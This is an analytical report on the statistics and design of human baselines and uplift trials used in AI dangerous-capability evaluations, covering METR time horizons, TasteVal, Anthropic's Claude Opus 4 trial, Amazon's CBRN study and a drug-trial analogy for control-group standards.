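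The estimated speed of progress is less sensitive to this choice. If maintainers were always ten times faster, every model's horizon would be a tenth as long, and the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time changes only if the ratio varies with the length of the task. The ratio seems to have varied this way when Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which engineers had estimated the working times. Compared with how long contractors took, the estimates were too low, especially for the easiest problems. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period.

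### Attempts that failed

METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who succeeded, leaving out those who failed. On the two sets of longer tasks, people made 558 attempts and succeeded in 286, or 51 per cent.

In a hypothetical example, four professionals attempt the same task. Two finish, one after two hours and the other after three. A third gives up after four hours, and the fourth is still working at the eight-hour time limit. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 2.4 hours. If the other two had succeeded when they stopped, the geometric mean of all four times would be 3.7 hours. Even that is too low, because both needed more time or would never have finished.

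Leaving out failures therefore makes difficult tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional, which understates the AI's ability. A model that solves this task half the time gets credit for a 2.4-hour task, although the average person hired would have needed at least 3.7 hours. But a professional may also have failed because they were poorly suited to the task or lost interest, in which case including the failure would make the task look too long.

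A model's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time. The professionals METR hired also failed about half the time on the longer tasks, so a model that solved half of those tasks would be roughly as reliable as they were, although people did not attempt every task equally often.

Few people contribute to each human completion time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined a later version of METR's data with 228 tasks. Typically about four people had attempted each task. METR had no usable human times for 29 per cent of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

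If the times of successful attempts at the same task typically vary by a factor of two in either direction, the geometric mean of two such times is uncertain by a factor of about 2.6 in either direction. These errors largely average out across hundreds of tasks, but a bias shared by everyone who supplied a time, as when they are all contractors new to a project, does not.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the models, but difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

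### Expert researchers in TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave its experts unusually good conditions. The benchmark uses eight tasks, such as improving the data used to train a model, to measure how well a person or a model chooses experiments in AI research and interprets the results. The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

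| Condition | Experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | At least 2, and 3 on average | 6 |
| Preparation | 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field | None beforehand |
| Computing budget | 40 hours on one specialised processor | The same |
| Time limit | 120 hours | The same |
| Who writes the code | A fixed AI coding agent | The same agent |
| AI help with choosing and interpreting experiments | Forbidden | Not applicable |
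| Result used | Best attempt on each task | Average over all attempts |
| Average cost per attempt | $9,123, including pay of $119 an hour | $282 for the best model |

Giving human experts and AI systems the same coding agent separates skill at choosing experiments from programming skill. Otherwise, a model could win by writing code quickly even if it chose poor experiments.

The main measure is the computing the best human attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it was more than twice as efficient as the best expert on each task. Two other leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 1.72 and 1.60, but their intervals included 1, which would mean no advantage.

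A second measure compares only the final results, regardless of how much computing they took. On a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14. The same runs could truthfully be summarised as "more than twice as good as the experts" or "14 per cent better than the experts", depending on the measure.

Comparing a model's average with the best human attempt favours the humans, so Opus 5.5's lead is stronger evidence than a lead over an average expert would be. But the best of three attempts is still a modest standard. By the earlier formula, it is better than about three-quarters of comparable experts on average, or two-thirds for a task with only two attempts. Testing ten experts per task would probably have raised the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in human performance, which makes the number of experts tested more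 important.

The published interval comes from resampling the tasks and the models' runs while keeping the experts' results fixed. Resampling the tasks captures some of the variation between experts, because different experts attempted different tasks. But if the baseline is too low on every task because few people attempted each one, resampling can't correct for that.

The experts also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. They could describe experiments only in words, and an automatic check rejected descriptions that were too vague or too detailed. It rejected 5.6 descriptions per attempt from the experts and 0.5 from Opus 5.5. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69 per cent between the first and last ten hours of computing, which suggests they were still getting used to the system early on. Rejected descriptions used none of the computing budget, so they took up the experts' time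 but did not directly lower their measured efficiency.

Whether the comparison was fair also depends on which resource the researchers held constant. The experts and models had the same computing budget, but an expert's attempt cost about 32 times as much as one by Opus 5.5. With equal spending, the model could have made many more attempts, and its lead would probably have been larger. However, the tasks had quick, clear scores, which much real research lacks. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, although the drop was not statistically significant. They didn't test experts under this condition, so its effect on the gap between experts and AI is unknown.

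### The cost of a good baseline

Screen resolution, like time limits, is often missing from the reports that *HumanVQA* audited. Of the 49 with a human baseline, 47 gave a numerical score, but only one gave the resolution of the screen on which people viewed the images. Resolution matters because fine detail can decide whether a person answers correctly.

Recruiting more experts is expensive, and the cost rises as AI improves because testing stronger models requires longer tasks, which take more of each specialist's time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that getting two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and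 could easily cost over a million dollars.

Even that budget would pay for only two people per task. If each independently had about a 50% chance of success, similar to METR's professionals on its longer tasks, about a quarter of the tasks would have no successful attempt and half would have only one. The human completion time for those tasks would be either a guess or a single person's time.

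## How group differences become a finding of significant uplift

An uplift study produces an average score or a success rate for each group. The developer then needs a rule for deciding whether the gap between the groups calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Amazon have both published such rules together with trial results, and applying their rules to the same data can lead to different conclusions.

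### Statistical significance and practical size

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if there is less than a 5 per cent probability that chance alone would produce one at least as large (*p* < 0.05). In ordinary English, and in Anthropic's phrase "significantly help", "significant" means large enough to matter.

A difference can be statistically significant without being practically important, and vice versa. Suppose scores on a 100-point test have a standard deviation of 20. With 10,000 people in each group, a gain of 1 point is statistically significant (*p* is about 0.0004) but would worry few people. With ten people in each group, a gain of 15 points might worry many people, even though it is not statistically significant (*p* is about 0.11).

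*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore advises researchers to state before the analysis how large an effect would matter in practice, because if they set that threshold after seeing the result, they can make almost any gain look large or small. It also recommends describing evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant.

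### Statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It rises with the number of participants and the size of the effect, and falls as people's scores vary more or the test for significance gets stricter. The table shows the power of a trial when AI truly adds 10 points and scores have a standard deviation of 20.

| People in each group | Power at *p* < 0.05 (%) | Power at *p* < 0.005 (%) |
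|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 4 |
| 25 | 41 | 13 |
| 64 | 80 | 49 |
| 105 | 95 | 78 |

A trial with ten people in each group would miss this gain about four times in five. If it did find a significant gain, the estimate would be badly inflated, because only an observed difference of nearly 19 points or more would be significant.

The two columns correspond to two published recommendations. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95 per cent power, at the 5 per cent significance level, to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends *p* < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. It suggests that researchers without better information plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size with 80 per cent power at *p* < 0.005 takes about 170 to 300 people per group. Few of the biology trials described so far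 have groups close to that size.

Small trials can still be informative. *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts that cost may force researchers to limit their samples, and asks only that they do not overstate the results. In 2024, for example, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people and found no sign of uplift. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) does not treat this as strong evidence either way. Everyone, including those without AI, had done well on the fairly basic tasks, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

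### Ruling out a dangerous effect

"No significant difference" means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. To rule out a dangerous effect, researchers have to show that the upper end of the confidence interval lies below a limit they set in advance. The table applies a limit of 10 points to four invented results.

| Gain in points (95% interval) | Statistically significant? | Gain of 10 points ruled out? |
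|---|---|---|
| 2 (1 to 3) | Yes | Yes |
| 1 (−4 to 6) | No | Yes |
| 2 (−12 to 16) | No | No |
| 18 (8 to 28) | Yes | No |

The second and third results would both appear in a summary as "no significant uplift", but only the second is reassuring. Active Site's main result was not reassuring either, because the interval for its risk ratio extended to 2.62.

Statisticians call the formal version equivalence testing. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, checks separately whether the effect is below an upper limit and above a lower one. A safety trial mainly needs the first check. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests whenever a result is not significant, and *Principles and Guidelines* suggests considering them when researchers expect little or no effect.

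### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 is the best-known case of a developer comparing an uplift result with a published number. The Future of Life Institute compared seven developers that year and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

According to the model's system card, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards, and could use its extended reasoning and research tools. Anthropic hired the participants through two contractors, and Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed scoring guide.

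| Group | Average score (%) | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25 ± 13 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42 ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63 ± 13 | 2.53 |

Dividing the rounded scores for Opus 4 gives 2.52, so Anthropic presumably used unrounded ones. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

Under Anthropic's limits, a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and a ratio of 2.8 or less "would keep risk at acceptable levels". A ratio above 2.8 would therefore not be reassuring, but it would not by itself show that a model is dangerous. Anthropic did not say what a ratio between 2.8 and 5 would mean.

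Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below the rule's threshold of 2.8. Anthropic nevertheless judged it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, and it released the model with them. Other evidence supported this judgment, including outside specialists' finding that the model substantially increased risk in parts of the acquisition process.

The caution was also justified statistically. Anthropic does not define the "±" figures. They can hardly be standard errors, because nearly everyone in the control group would then have had to score close to 0 or 100, given about nine people per group. The table shows rough 95 per cent intervals for the ratios under the two more plausible readings, assuming nine people in each group.

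| Meaning of "±" | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.7 to 3.7 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| 95% margin of error on the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |

Under both readings, Opus 4's gain is statistically significant and its true ratio could easily exceed 2.8. For Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released with weaker protections, the first reading rules out a ratio of 2.8 and the second doesn't quite rule it out. Vaccaro and colleagues list Opus 4's gain as significant and Sonnet 4's as not significant, which fits the second reading better. The Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable than the released one.

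If the "±" figures are standard deviations, then with the same averages Anthropic would have needed about 110 people in each group to bring the upper end of Opus 4's interval below 2.8.

### How the control score moves the ratio

The verdict was also sensitive to the control group's score. If that group had averaged 22.5 per cent instead of 25, the treatment group's 63 per cent would have given a ratio of exactly 2.8. In a group of nine, one person scoring 22.5 points lower would shift the average by that much. With the control average at 25 per cent, the treatment group would have needed to score 70 per cent, 7 points higher, to reach the same ratio.

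| Control score (%) | Ratio if the AI group scores 63% | AI group's score for a ratio of 2.8 (%) | AI group's score for a ratio of 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.15 | 56 | 100 |
| 22.5 | 2.80 | 63 | Impossible |
| 25 | 2.52 | 70 | Impossible |
| 30 | 2.10 | 84 | Impossible |
| 35.7 | 1.76 | 100 | Impossible |
| 40 | 1.58 | Impossible | Impossible |

The table assumes that 100 per cent is the highest possible score. If the control group scored above 35.7 per cent (100 ÷ 2.8), no AI system could reach the lower limit, however useful it was. A developer could then clear every future model, even unintentionally, by recruiting somewhat more skilled participants or giving the control group better papers.

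Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative to the ratio of 5, but did not define it. Ho and Berg suggest that it might be the gain divided by the AI group's score. This formula gives 0.8 when the ratio is 5, so the two figures would be the same unreachable limit. If raw uplift is instead the difference between the scores, the AI group would have needed to score 105 per cent to reach 0.8.

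A third reading comes from the system card for the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where Anthropic had registered in advance that an average score of 80 per cent with AI would indicate ASL-3 capabilities. That threshold is reachable and doesn't depend on the control group. Opus 4 falls short under all three readings, but a later model could reach the threshold under one reading and not the others.

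According to the same card, Anthropic's threat analysis concerned a "real-world" uplift trial, and the company used similar limits for its written test. It considered this conservative because written plans leave out obstacles such as hands-on skill and access to materials. If a written test exaggerates what AI adds, its results will reach a limit designed for real attacks before AI provides that much uplift in practice.

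But the written test also gives partial credit, which can have the opposite effect. In reality very few novices would succeed without AI, so a large ratio is possible. On the written test, the control group scored 25 per cent, so a ratio of 5 was impossible because even a perfect score with AI would be only 4 times as high.

The scoring guide matters for the same reason. If Deloitte had added 10 points' worth of easy items that everybody got right, the scores would have been 35 and 73, and the ratio 2.1. If it had removed 10 such points, the scores would have been 15 and 53, and the ratio 3.5. In one actual case, Anthropic first reported a ratio of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was later revised to 1.53 under Deloitte's updated guide.

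### Amazon's study

In their 2026 study of an unreleased Amazon model, Gupta and colleagues wanted criteria that other teams could reuse, and they tested all four kinds of weapon instead of biology alone. More than 7,000 invitations yielded 527 usable participants, although the group sizes they list add up to 531.

The minimum and maximum levels of training differed by domain. The limits for chemical and radiological plans resembled the coursework limits for biology described earlier. Nuclear plans had no minimum because the scenario concerned smuggling, which ordinary degree courses don't cover.

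The researchers divided the participants in each domain into three groups, trying to balance their experience with language models:

- Group A planned without AI on the first day and revised the plan with AI on the second.
- Group B planned without AI on the first day and then left.
- Group C planned with AI on the first day and then left.

The first day lasted six hours and the second lasted four. Comparing Group C's plans with the first-day plans of Groups A and B gives "generative uplift", the gain in planning from scratch. Comparing Group A's second-day plans with its own first-day plans gives "revisionist uplift".

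At least two technical and two operational specialists scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used AI. Among other things, they rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage and estimated the chance that the whole plan would work. If two scores differed too much, another specialist joined the scoring.

To count as "material uplift" under the central rule, a gain on at least one measure had to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after correction for multiple comparisons and equal to at least 10 per cent of the measure's range. Both conditions had to hold for planning from scratch and for revision.

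| Domain | People in the three groups | AI-assisted plans rated expert-level (%) | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | 69 | No |
| Biological | 139 | 19 | No |
| Radiological | 120 | 68 | Yes |
| Nuclear | 135 | 26 | No |

The chemical and radiological plans received almost the same share of expert-level ratings, but only the radiological domain met the rule for uplift. The expert-level rating is one of several supporting criteria that use only plans written with AI. It can't show what the model added without the same figure for unaided plans.

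The written results do not fully match the rule. For the radiological domain, Gupta and colleagues describe a significant gain in planning from scratch on technical measures, and their recommended follow-up also concerns that gain. They mark the domain as having met the rule, and elsewhere call it "slightly above" the threshold, but they don't describe the gain in revision that the rule requires on the same measure. For chemical plans, they report a gain in revision on operational measures but no technical uplift.

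Amazon trained the model further to reduce the radiological risk and updated its content filters before wider release. According to Gupta and colleagues, the modified model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test. But because the rule requires strong evidence of uplift, failing to meet it is only weak evidence that there is no uplift. Even an unchanged model that barely met the rule the first time could fail to meet it by chance on a repeat test.

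### The missing comparison on the second day

Nobody revised a plan without AI, so the revision estimate includes any benefit of having a second day to work on the plan.

| Group | First-day score | Second-day score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revises with AI | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| Revises without AI | 40 | 48 | 8 |

Amazon's design would measure the 12-point gain, which exceeds the 10-point limit, although only 12 − 8 = 4 points of it are due to AI. The researchers could have measured the second row by asking Group B, or half of it, to come back for the second day with the internet alone.

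Gupta and colleagues do not list this among the study's limitations. They say they wanted both estimates because creating a plan and improving one are different abilities, and measuring only one could mislead. Their results support this, since the two comparisons produced statistically significant changes in opposite directions in at least one domain.

The extra day did not improve every aspect of the plans. Technical specialists gave radiological plans an average 28 per cent chance of successful delivery when participants had AI from the start, but 17 per cent when they added it on the second day. Operational specialists rated the revised plans higher, at 28 per cent against 21 per cent for plans made with AI from the start. Perhaps participants who had begun badly kept the technical core of their plans and improved the logistics.

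### Rules with several joint conditions

Although the missing comparison makes uplift easier to find, the rule makes it harder, because the gains in both planning and revision must reach 10 per cent of the scale. If a model's true gain is exactly 10 per cent on each, the observed gain will fall below that threshold by chance about half the time. If the two comparisons are independent, both will reach it only about a quarter of the time, even before any test of significance.

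Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a significant finding even less likely. A biological plan is scored on 29 measures, five for each of its five graded stages and four for the whole plan. Gupta and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests. If they applied it to all 29, a difference on any measure would need a *p*-value below about 0.0017 to be significant.

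With the biological groups in this study (49 people against 90), a true gain of half a standard deviation would be significant about 80 per cent of the time at the ordinary level, but only about 38 per cent after that correction. If the revision comparison had the same power and were independent, a given measure would pass both comparisons about 14 per cent of the time. Only one of the 29 measures has to pass, so the chance for the domain as a whole is higher, but less so than if the measures were independent, because a participant who writes a good plan tends to score well on most of them.

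The authors adopted the joint rule to give confidence that a finding reflects a substantive improvement "rather than statistical noise". Their concern about noise is justified, because with 29 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, a useless model would produce at least one false positive 77 per cent of the time. They also fixed the criteria before collecting data so that nobody could rationalise the result afterwards, which is a strength of the study.

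However, the correction already deals with most of the noise, and requiring success in both planning and revision then excludes models that are dangerous in only one way. A much better first plan from a model helps an attacker even if the model is not good at editing. A rule that accepted either kind of gain, with a correction for testing both, would control false alarms without missing these models.

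### Ratio and difference as decision measures

Anthropic's limits are ratios, while Amazon's 10 per cent rule is a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio as the main measure because it is easy to understand and has no units, so people can compare studies that use different scales. But ratios are comparable across studies only if zero means the same thing on each scale, and adding easy marks to a test changes what zero means.

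Opus 4 added 38 points and Sonnet 4 added 17 in the Anthropic trial, so both gains would have been well above Amazon's limit of 10 per cent of the scale. Sonnet 4's gain looks acceptable only under the ratio rule.

A difference rule has its own weakness, because it can miss even a many-fold increase when scores are low. Technical specialists gave AI-assisted biological plans an average 7 per cent chance of successful delivery. Even if they had given every unaided plan no chance, the gain on that measure would have been 7 percentage points, and the rule requires 10.

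A limit set as a ratio can therefore miss a real effect when the control group does well, and a limit set as a difference can miss one when almost nobody does well. For an outcome such as the chance of a mass-casualty attack, the difference measures harm better because it can be multiplied by the number of people who might try, but the limit has to be far smaller than 10 points. For a written score with partial credit, a limit of 10 points may be reasonable. The ratio adds little in that case, and it is sensitive to how the test awards its easiest marks.

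### The burden of proof

Every rule also has a default for inconclusive results. Amazon's rule allows a finding of uplift only if the evidence is strong, so a weak trial ends with no finding. Anthropic's policy in 2025 had the opposite default. It required stronger safeguards for a model that reached a threshold. When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections, it explained that this requirement also covered a model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. By June 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5 as having capabilities relevant to known weapons.

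Vaccaro and colleagues support a precautionary default because they think overlooking a model that helps an attacker cross a catastrophic threshold is worse than raising a false alarm. They warn that strict corrections for multiple tests can hide real risks, and they want researchers to publish both corrected and uncorrected *p*-values. They have in mind results like those of OpenAI's 2024 trial, whose gains were not significant after correction.

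A simple calculation makes the argument precise. Let *M* be the cost of missing a dangerous model and *F* the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting a model is the better choice whenever the probability that it is dangerous exceeds

*F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, acting minimises expected harm once the probability of danger exceeds 5 per cent. A developer that waits until it is 95 per cent sure of the danger is treating false alarms as the more harmful mistake. Estimating the two harms is difficult. False alarms can lead to filters that block legitimate biologists, and a rule that flags every model doesn't help anyone identify the dangerous ones.

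*Principles and Guidelines* is stricter about positive findings because the field is young, researchers have many choices in their analysis, and early false positives could set bad precedents. That justifies caution before announcing that AI has a particular effect, but it doesn't justify releasing a model without safeguards, because failing to find harm with a strict test doesn't establish that the model is safe. The two papers use different *p*-values, but both offer equivalence testing as the way to support a claim that an effect is small.

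### Two rules and one set of results

In a hypothetical trial, 40 people plan a harmless laboratory task using the internet and score an average of 30 points out of 100. Another 40 plan the same task using the internet and an AI system, and average 36. Scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 20. The gain is 6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −3 to 15. Two developers agree that a gain of 10 points would be dangerous, but they use different rules to judge the result.

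| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen safeguards only if the gain is statistically significant and at least 10 points | *p* is about 0.18, and the gain is 6 points | No stronger safeguards |
| Strengthen safeguards unless the upper end of the interval is below 10 points | The upper end is about 15 points | Stronger safeguards |

The first developer could truthfully announce that its trial found no significant uplift, and the second that its trial could not rule out dangerous uplift.

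With 200 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would run from about 2.1 to 9.9 points. The gain would be statistically significant but too small to count as dangerous, so neither rule would require stronger safeguards. Only the second developer has a reason to pay for the extra 320 participants, because the first already has the verdict it prefers and a larger trial could only jeopardize it.

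## What a testing standard could fix

Developers usually choose the control group in trials of their own models, or hire the contractor that chooses it, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon did in the trials described above. The developer also decides when to release the model, and delay costs it money.

### Room to choose

According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, in-house teams and outside evaluators often test models under intense time pressure, which makes errors more likely. A hurried team will tend to recruit whoever is available, keep the groups small and shorten the sessions. Small groups rarely produce a statistically significant difference, so if a model fails only when the difference is significant, the team can pass it without meaning to.

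A developer could also deliberately choose the comparison that favours its model. In the earlier hypothetical study of 400 biology students, the new model added 22, 19 or 3 percentage points depending on the control group's tools, and a company could defend any of the three comparisons. It would have even more freedom if it could choose after seeing the data. Suppose four analyses are defensible and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of clearing the model. At least one of them will clear it about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Analyses of the same data tend to agree, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 50 per cent.

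Developers have room to choose a control group that makes a model look safe, but the published trials contain no evidence that any developer did so deliberately. STREAM cites companies in other industries that distorted safety evidence. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and Merck obscured data on the heart risks of its drug Vioxx for five years. STREAM's examples from AI concern general claims about capability, such as those that compare a new model with competitors' outdated scores. It describes similar behaviour in AI safety testing as something that could happen in the future.

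*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three developers' safety reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other papers, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the rest, but the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests. Readers needed this comparison to judge the model, but they can't tell from its absence why Google DeepMind left it out.

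OpenAI's report on its o3 model shows how hard it is to infer a motive. On a virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent when they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later required them to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35. OpenAI's format may have hidden a real improvement, but SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out.

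Some known choices went against the developer's commercial interest. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 even though the trial result was below its limit, and OpenAI's comparison with 2021 tools makes uplift look larger than a comparison with current AI would. A standard would still be useful if no developer cheated, because without one, outsiders can't tell whether a choice was careful or just convenient, and a careful developer can't prove that it was careful.

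### What existing texts require

STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting a test. To meet its minimum for a human baseline, a developer must report who took part, how long they had and what they could use. For full credit, it must also describe how it recruited and motivated the participants and how long they spent on a typical question. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why. Even the minimum would be a large improvement on most of the reports in the *HumanVQA* audit.

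However, STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test. A company that runs a badly designed test can still comply fully if it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. The 28 criteria also exclude uplift studies, for which an appendix offers only provisional advice, such as disclosing how developers defined a novice and what they did to prevent contamination.

STREAM refers readers to a 2025 checklist by Wei and colleagues for advice on designing a human baseline as well as disclosing its details. Evaluators should calculate the sample size from the statistical power they need, offer incentives that make people try, and where possible imitate the conditions a potential attacker would face, but they still choose the people and the tools.

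The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* are stricter about method. They set a strict significance level and require researchers to register the trial in advance and publish who had authority over its design. Researchers must also specify and justify their control condition, which could be no tool, an alternative tool, standard practice or a placebo interface that looks the same as the AI group's screen but has the AI features disabled. The guidelines are a starting point, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

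Some researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed want the field to agree on standard sets of tools for control groups in common settings, such as academic research or professional services. Researchers would also name the technology that AI displaces in each study and match the control group to the decision the trial is meant to inform. The standard sets would prescribe which tools a control group gets, but the proposal doesn't yet list the tools.

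The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the closest connection to law. Companies that sign it commit to state-of-the-art evaluations, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists human uplift studies as an example. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the code requires test methods that match the abilities of potential misusers. The examples given, which include computing power, tools, fine-tuning and prompts, concern how testers draw out a model's abilities and don't specify what people without the model may use.

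The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued draft guidance in 2025 on the misuse of powerful models. According to Gupta and colleagues, its advice includes testing models in conditions that resemble their expected use.

Amazon's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines an uplift study as a comparison between a group with access to the frontier model and a group without it. The definition links to one of the Frontier Model Forum's papers on types of safety test. Under this definition, a control group could use no AI at all or a competitor's best chatbot.

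| Text | What it does about the comparison group | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Requires disclosure | Nobody |
| Checklist by Wei and colleagues | Recommends how to run and report a baseline | Nobody |
| *Principles and Guidelines* | Prescribes statistical methods; requires a justification for the control condition | Nobody |
| Conventions in Paskov and colleagues | Would prescribe standard bundles of tools | Nobody |
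| EU code | Prescribes the quality of evaluations in general terms | Companies that sign it |
| NIST's draft guidance | Recommends realistic conditions | Nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum papers | Describe the comparison in general terms | Nobody |

Even the EU code is optional, since companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. A developer could follow the advice in all of these texts and still be free to give its control group either a search engine or last year's chatbot.

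### The drug-trial precedent

Drug regulators dealt with a similar problem decades ago. A company can make a new drug look good by comparing it with a weak alternative, such as an older drug at too low a dose. ICH, a body that brings together drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry, has an international guideline on choosing the comparison, *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), known as E10. ICH recommended it for adoption in the European Union, Japan and the United States, and the European Medicines Agency still lists it as in effect (*ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*).

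E10 establishes a common vocabulary for control groups. It divides them into five types: placebo, no treatment, a different dose of the same drug, an existing drug, and patients from outside the trial, such as those treated in the past. For each type, it explains what a trial can show and where it can mislead.

It also sets limits. Companies should rely on outside patients only when the drug's effect is dramatic and the disease takes a predictable course. They should generally not give patients a placebo in place of a treatment that prevents death or permanent harm. If they compare their drug with an existing one, the dose and the choice of patients must not favour either drug.

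Within these limits, the company proposes and justifies a control group, and the regulator can reject its argument. The American edition, FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), is nonbinding guidance, so companies may take another approach if it meets the legal requirements.

The most useful idea for AI testing is assay sensitivity, ICH's term for a trial's ability to distinguish a treatment that works from one that doesn't. If a new drug and an old one produce equal results, both may have worked or neither may have. A third group on a placebo can settle the question, because if the old drug beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect.

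An uplift trial that finds no difference is ambiguous in the same way. Researchers could add a group that gets help they already expect to work, such as a specialist adviser. The table shows two invented trials with 100 people in each group.

| | Internet only (%) | New AI model (%) | Specialist adviser (%) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 5 | 6 | 7 | The task may be too hard for any help to show |
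| Second trial | 5 | 6 | 30 | Help makes a difference, and the model gave little |

The model's gain is 1 point in both trials, but only the second result is reassuring. Even in that trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −5 to 7 points. The Active Site trial had no such group, which is one reason its low completion rates were so hard to interpret.

AI trials differ from drug trials in their sponsors' incentives. A drug company usually hopes to find an effect, so it is hurt by skipped doses or a small sample, which can make the drug look useless. A developer that wants to release an AI model benefits when a trial finds no effect, so contamination and small samples work in its favour. A standard for AI therefore has to be stricter than E10 about trials that find no effect.

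Drug companies can recruit the kind of patients who will take the drug, while AI developers need stand-ins for attackers. The search engine that a control group uses changes over time, whereas a placebo tablet stays the same for decades. Participants also know whether they are using a chatbot, so researchers can't blind them as they would with a placebo. A new drug needs a regulator's approval before it goes on sale, but AI developers generally decide for themselves when to release a model.

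### A specimen clause

The following clause covers OpenAI's High threshold for help with known biological threats. Participants write a plan for a harmless task that resembles part of the dangerous work, and specialists score it from 0 to 100 without knowing who had AI. Today's non-AI tools stand in for the tools of 2021, which nobody can fully recreate. The numbers are illustrative.

| Subject | Rule | Reason |
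|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Participants have passed one to three university biology courses, have no life science degree and have spent at most 40 hours in a laboratory. At least half use an AI assistant every week. | People with less training may be unable to start, and people with more need less help. Practised users get closer to what the model can offer. |
| Control tools | The control group uses the search engines, websites, databases and software on a public list dated 1 January 2027, with AI answers switched off. | Other teams can give their control groups the same tools, and nobody can switch to a stronger comparison unnoticed. |
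| New model | The AI group has the same tools and one fixed version of the new model, without its safeguards. | Attackers may get around safeguards, and an update during the trial would blur the result. |
| Second comparator | A third group has the same tools and a named open-weight model that an outside assessor stores unchanged. | The group shows what the release adds to AI that nobody can withdraw, and whether the trial can detect help at all. |
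| Pay | All groups earn the same hourly wage, plus a bonus for each completed stage worth up to half their wages in total. | Bonuses keep people working, and several small ones tempt people to cheat less than one large prize. |
| Training | Everyone takes the same four-hour course on using AI before random assignment. The course contains no biology. | A course for the AI group alone could also teach that group about the task. |
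| Contamination | The developer logs the tools that participants use and runs a survey with no penalty for admitting AI use. It counts control participants who don't answer as users. | The developer gains nothing from failing to follow up with people who drop out. |
| Sample size | Each of the three groups has 175 people. | A trial of this size will usually clear a model that adds little. |
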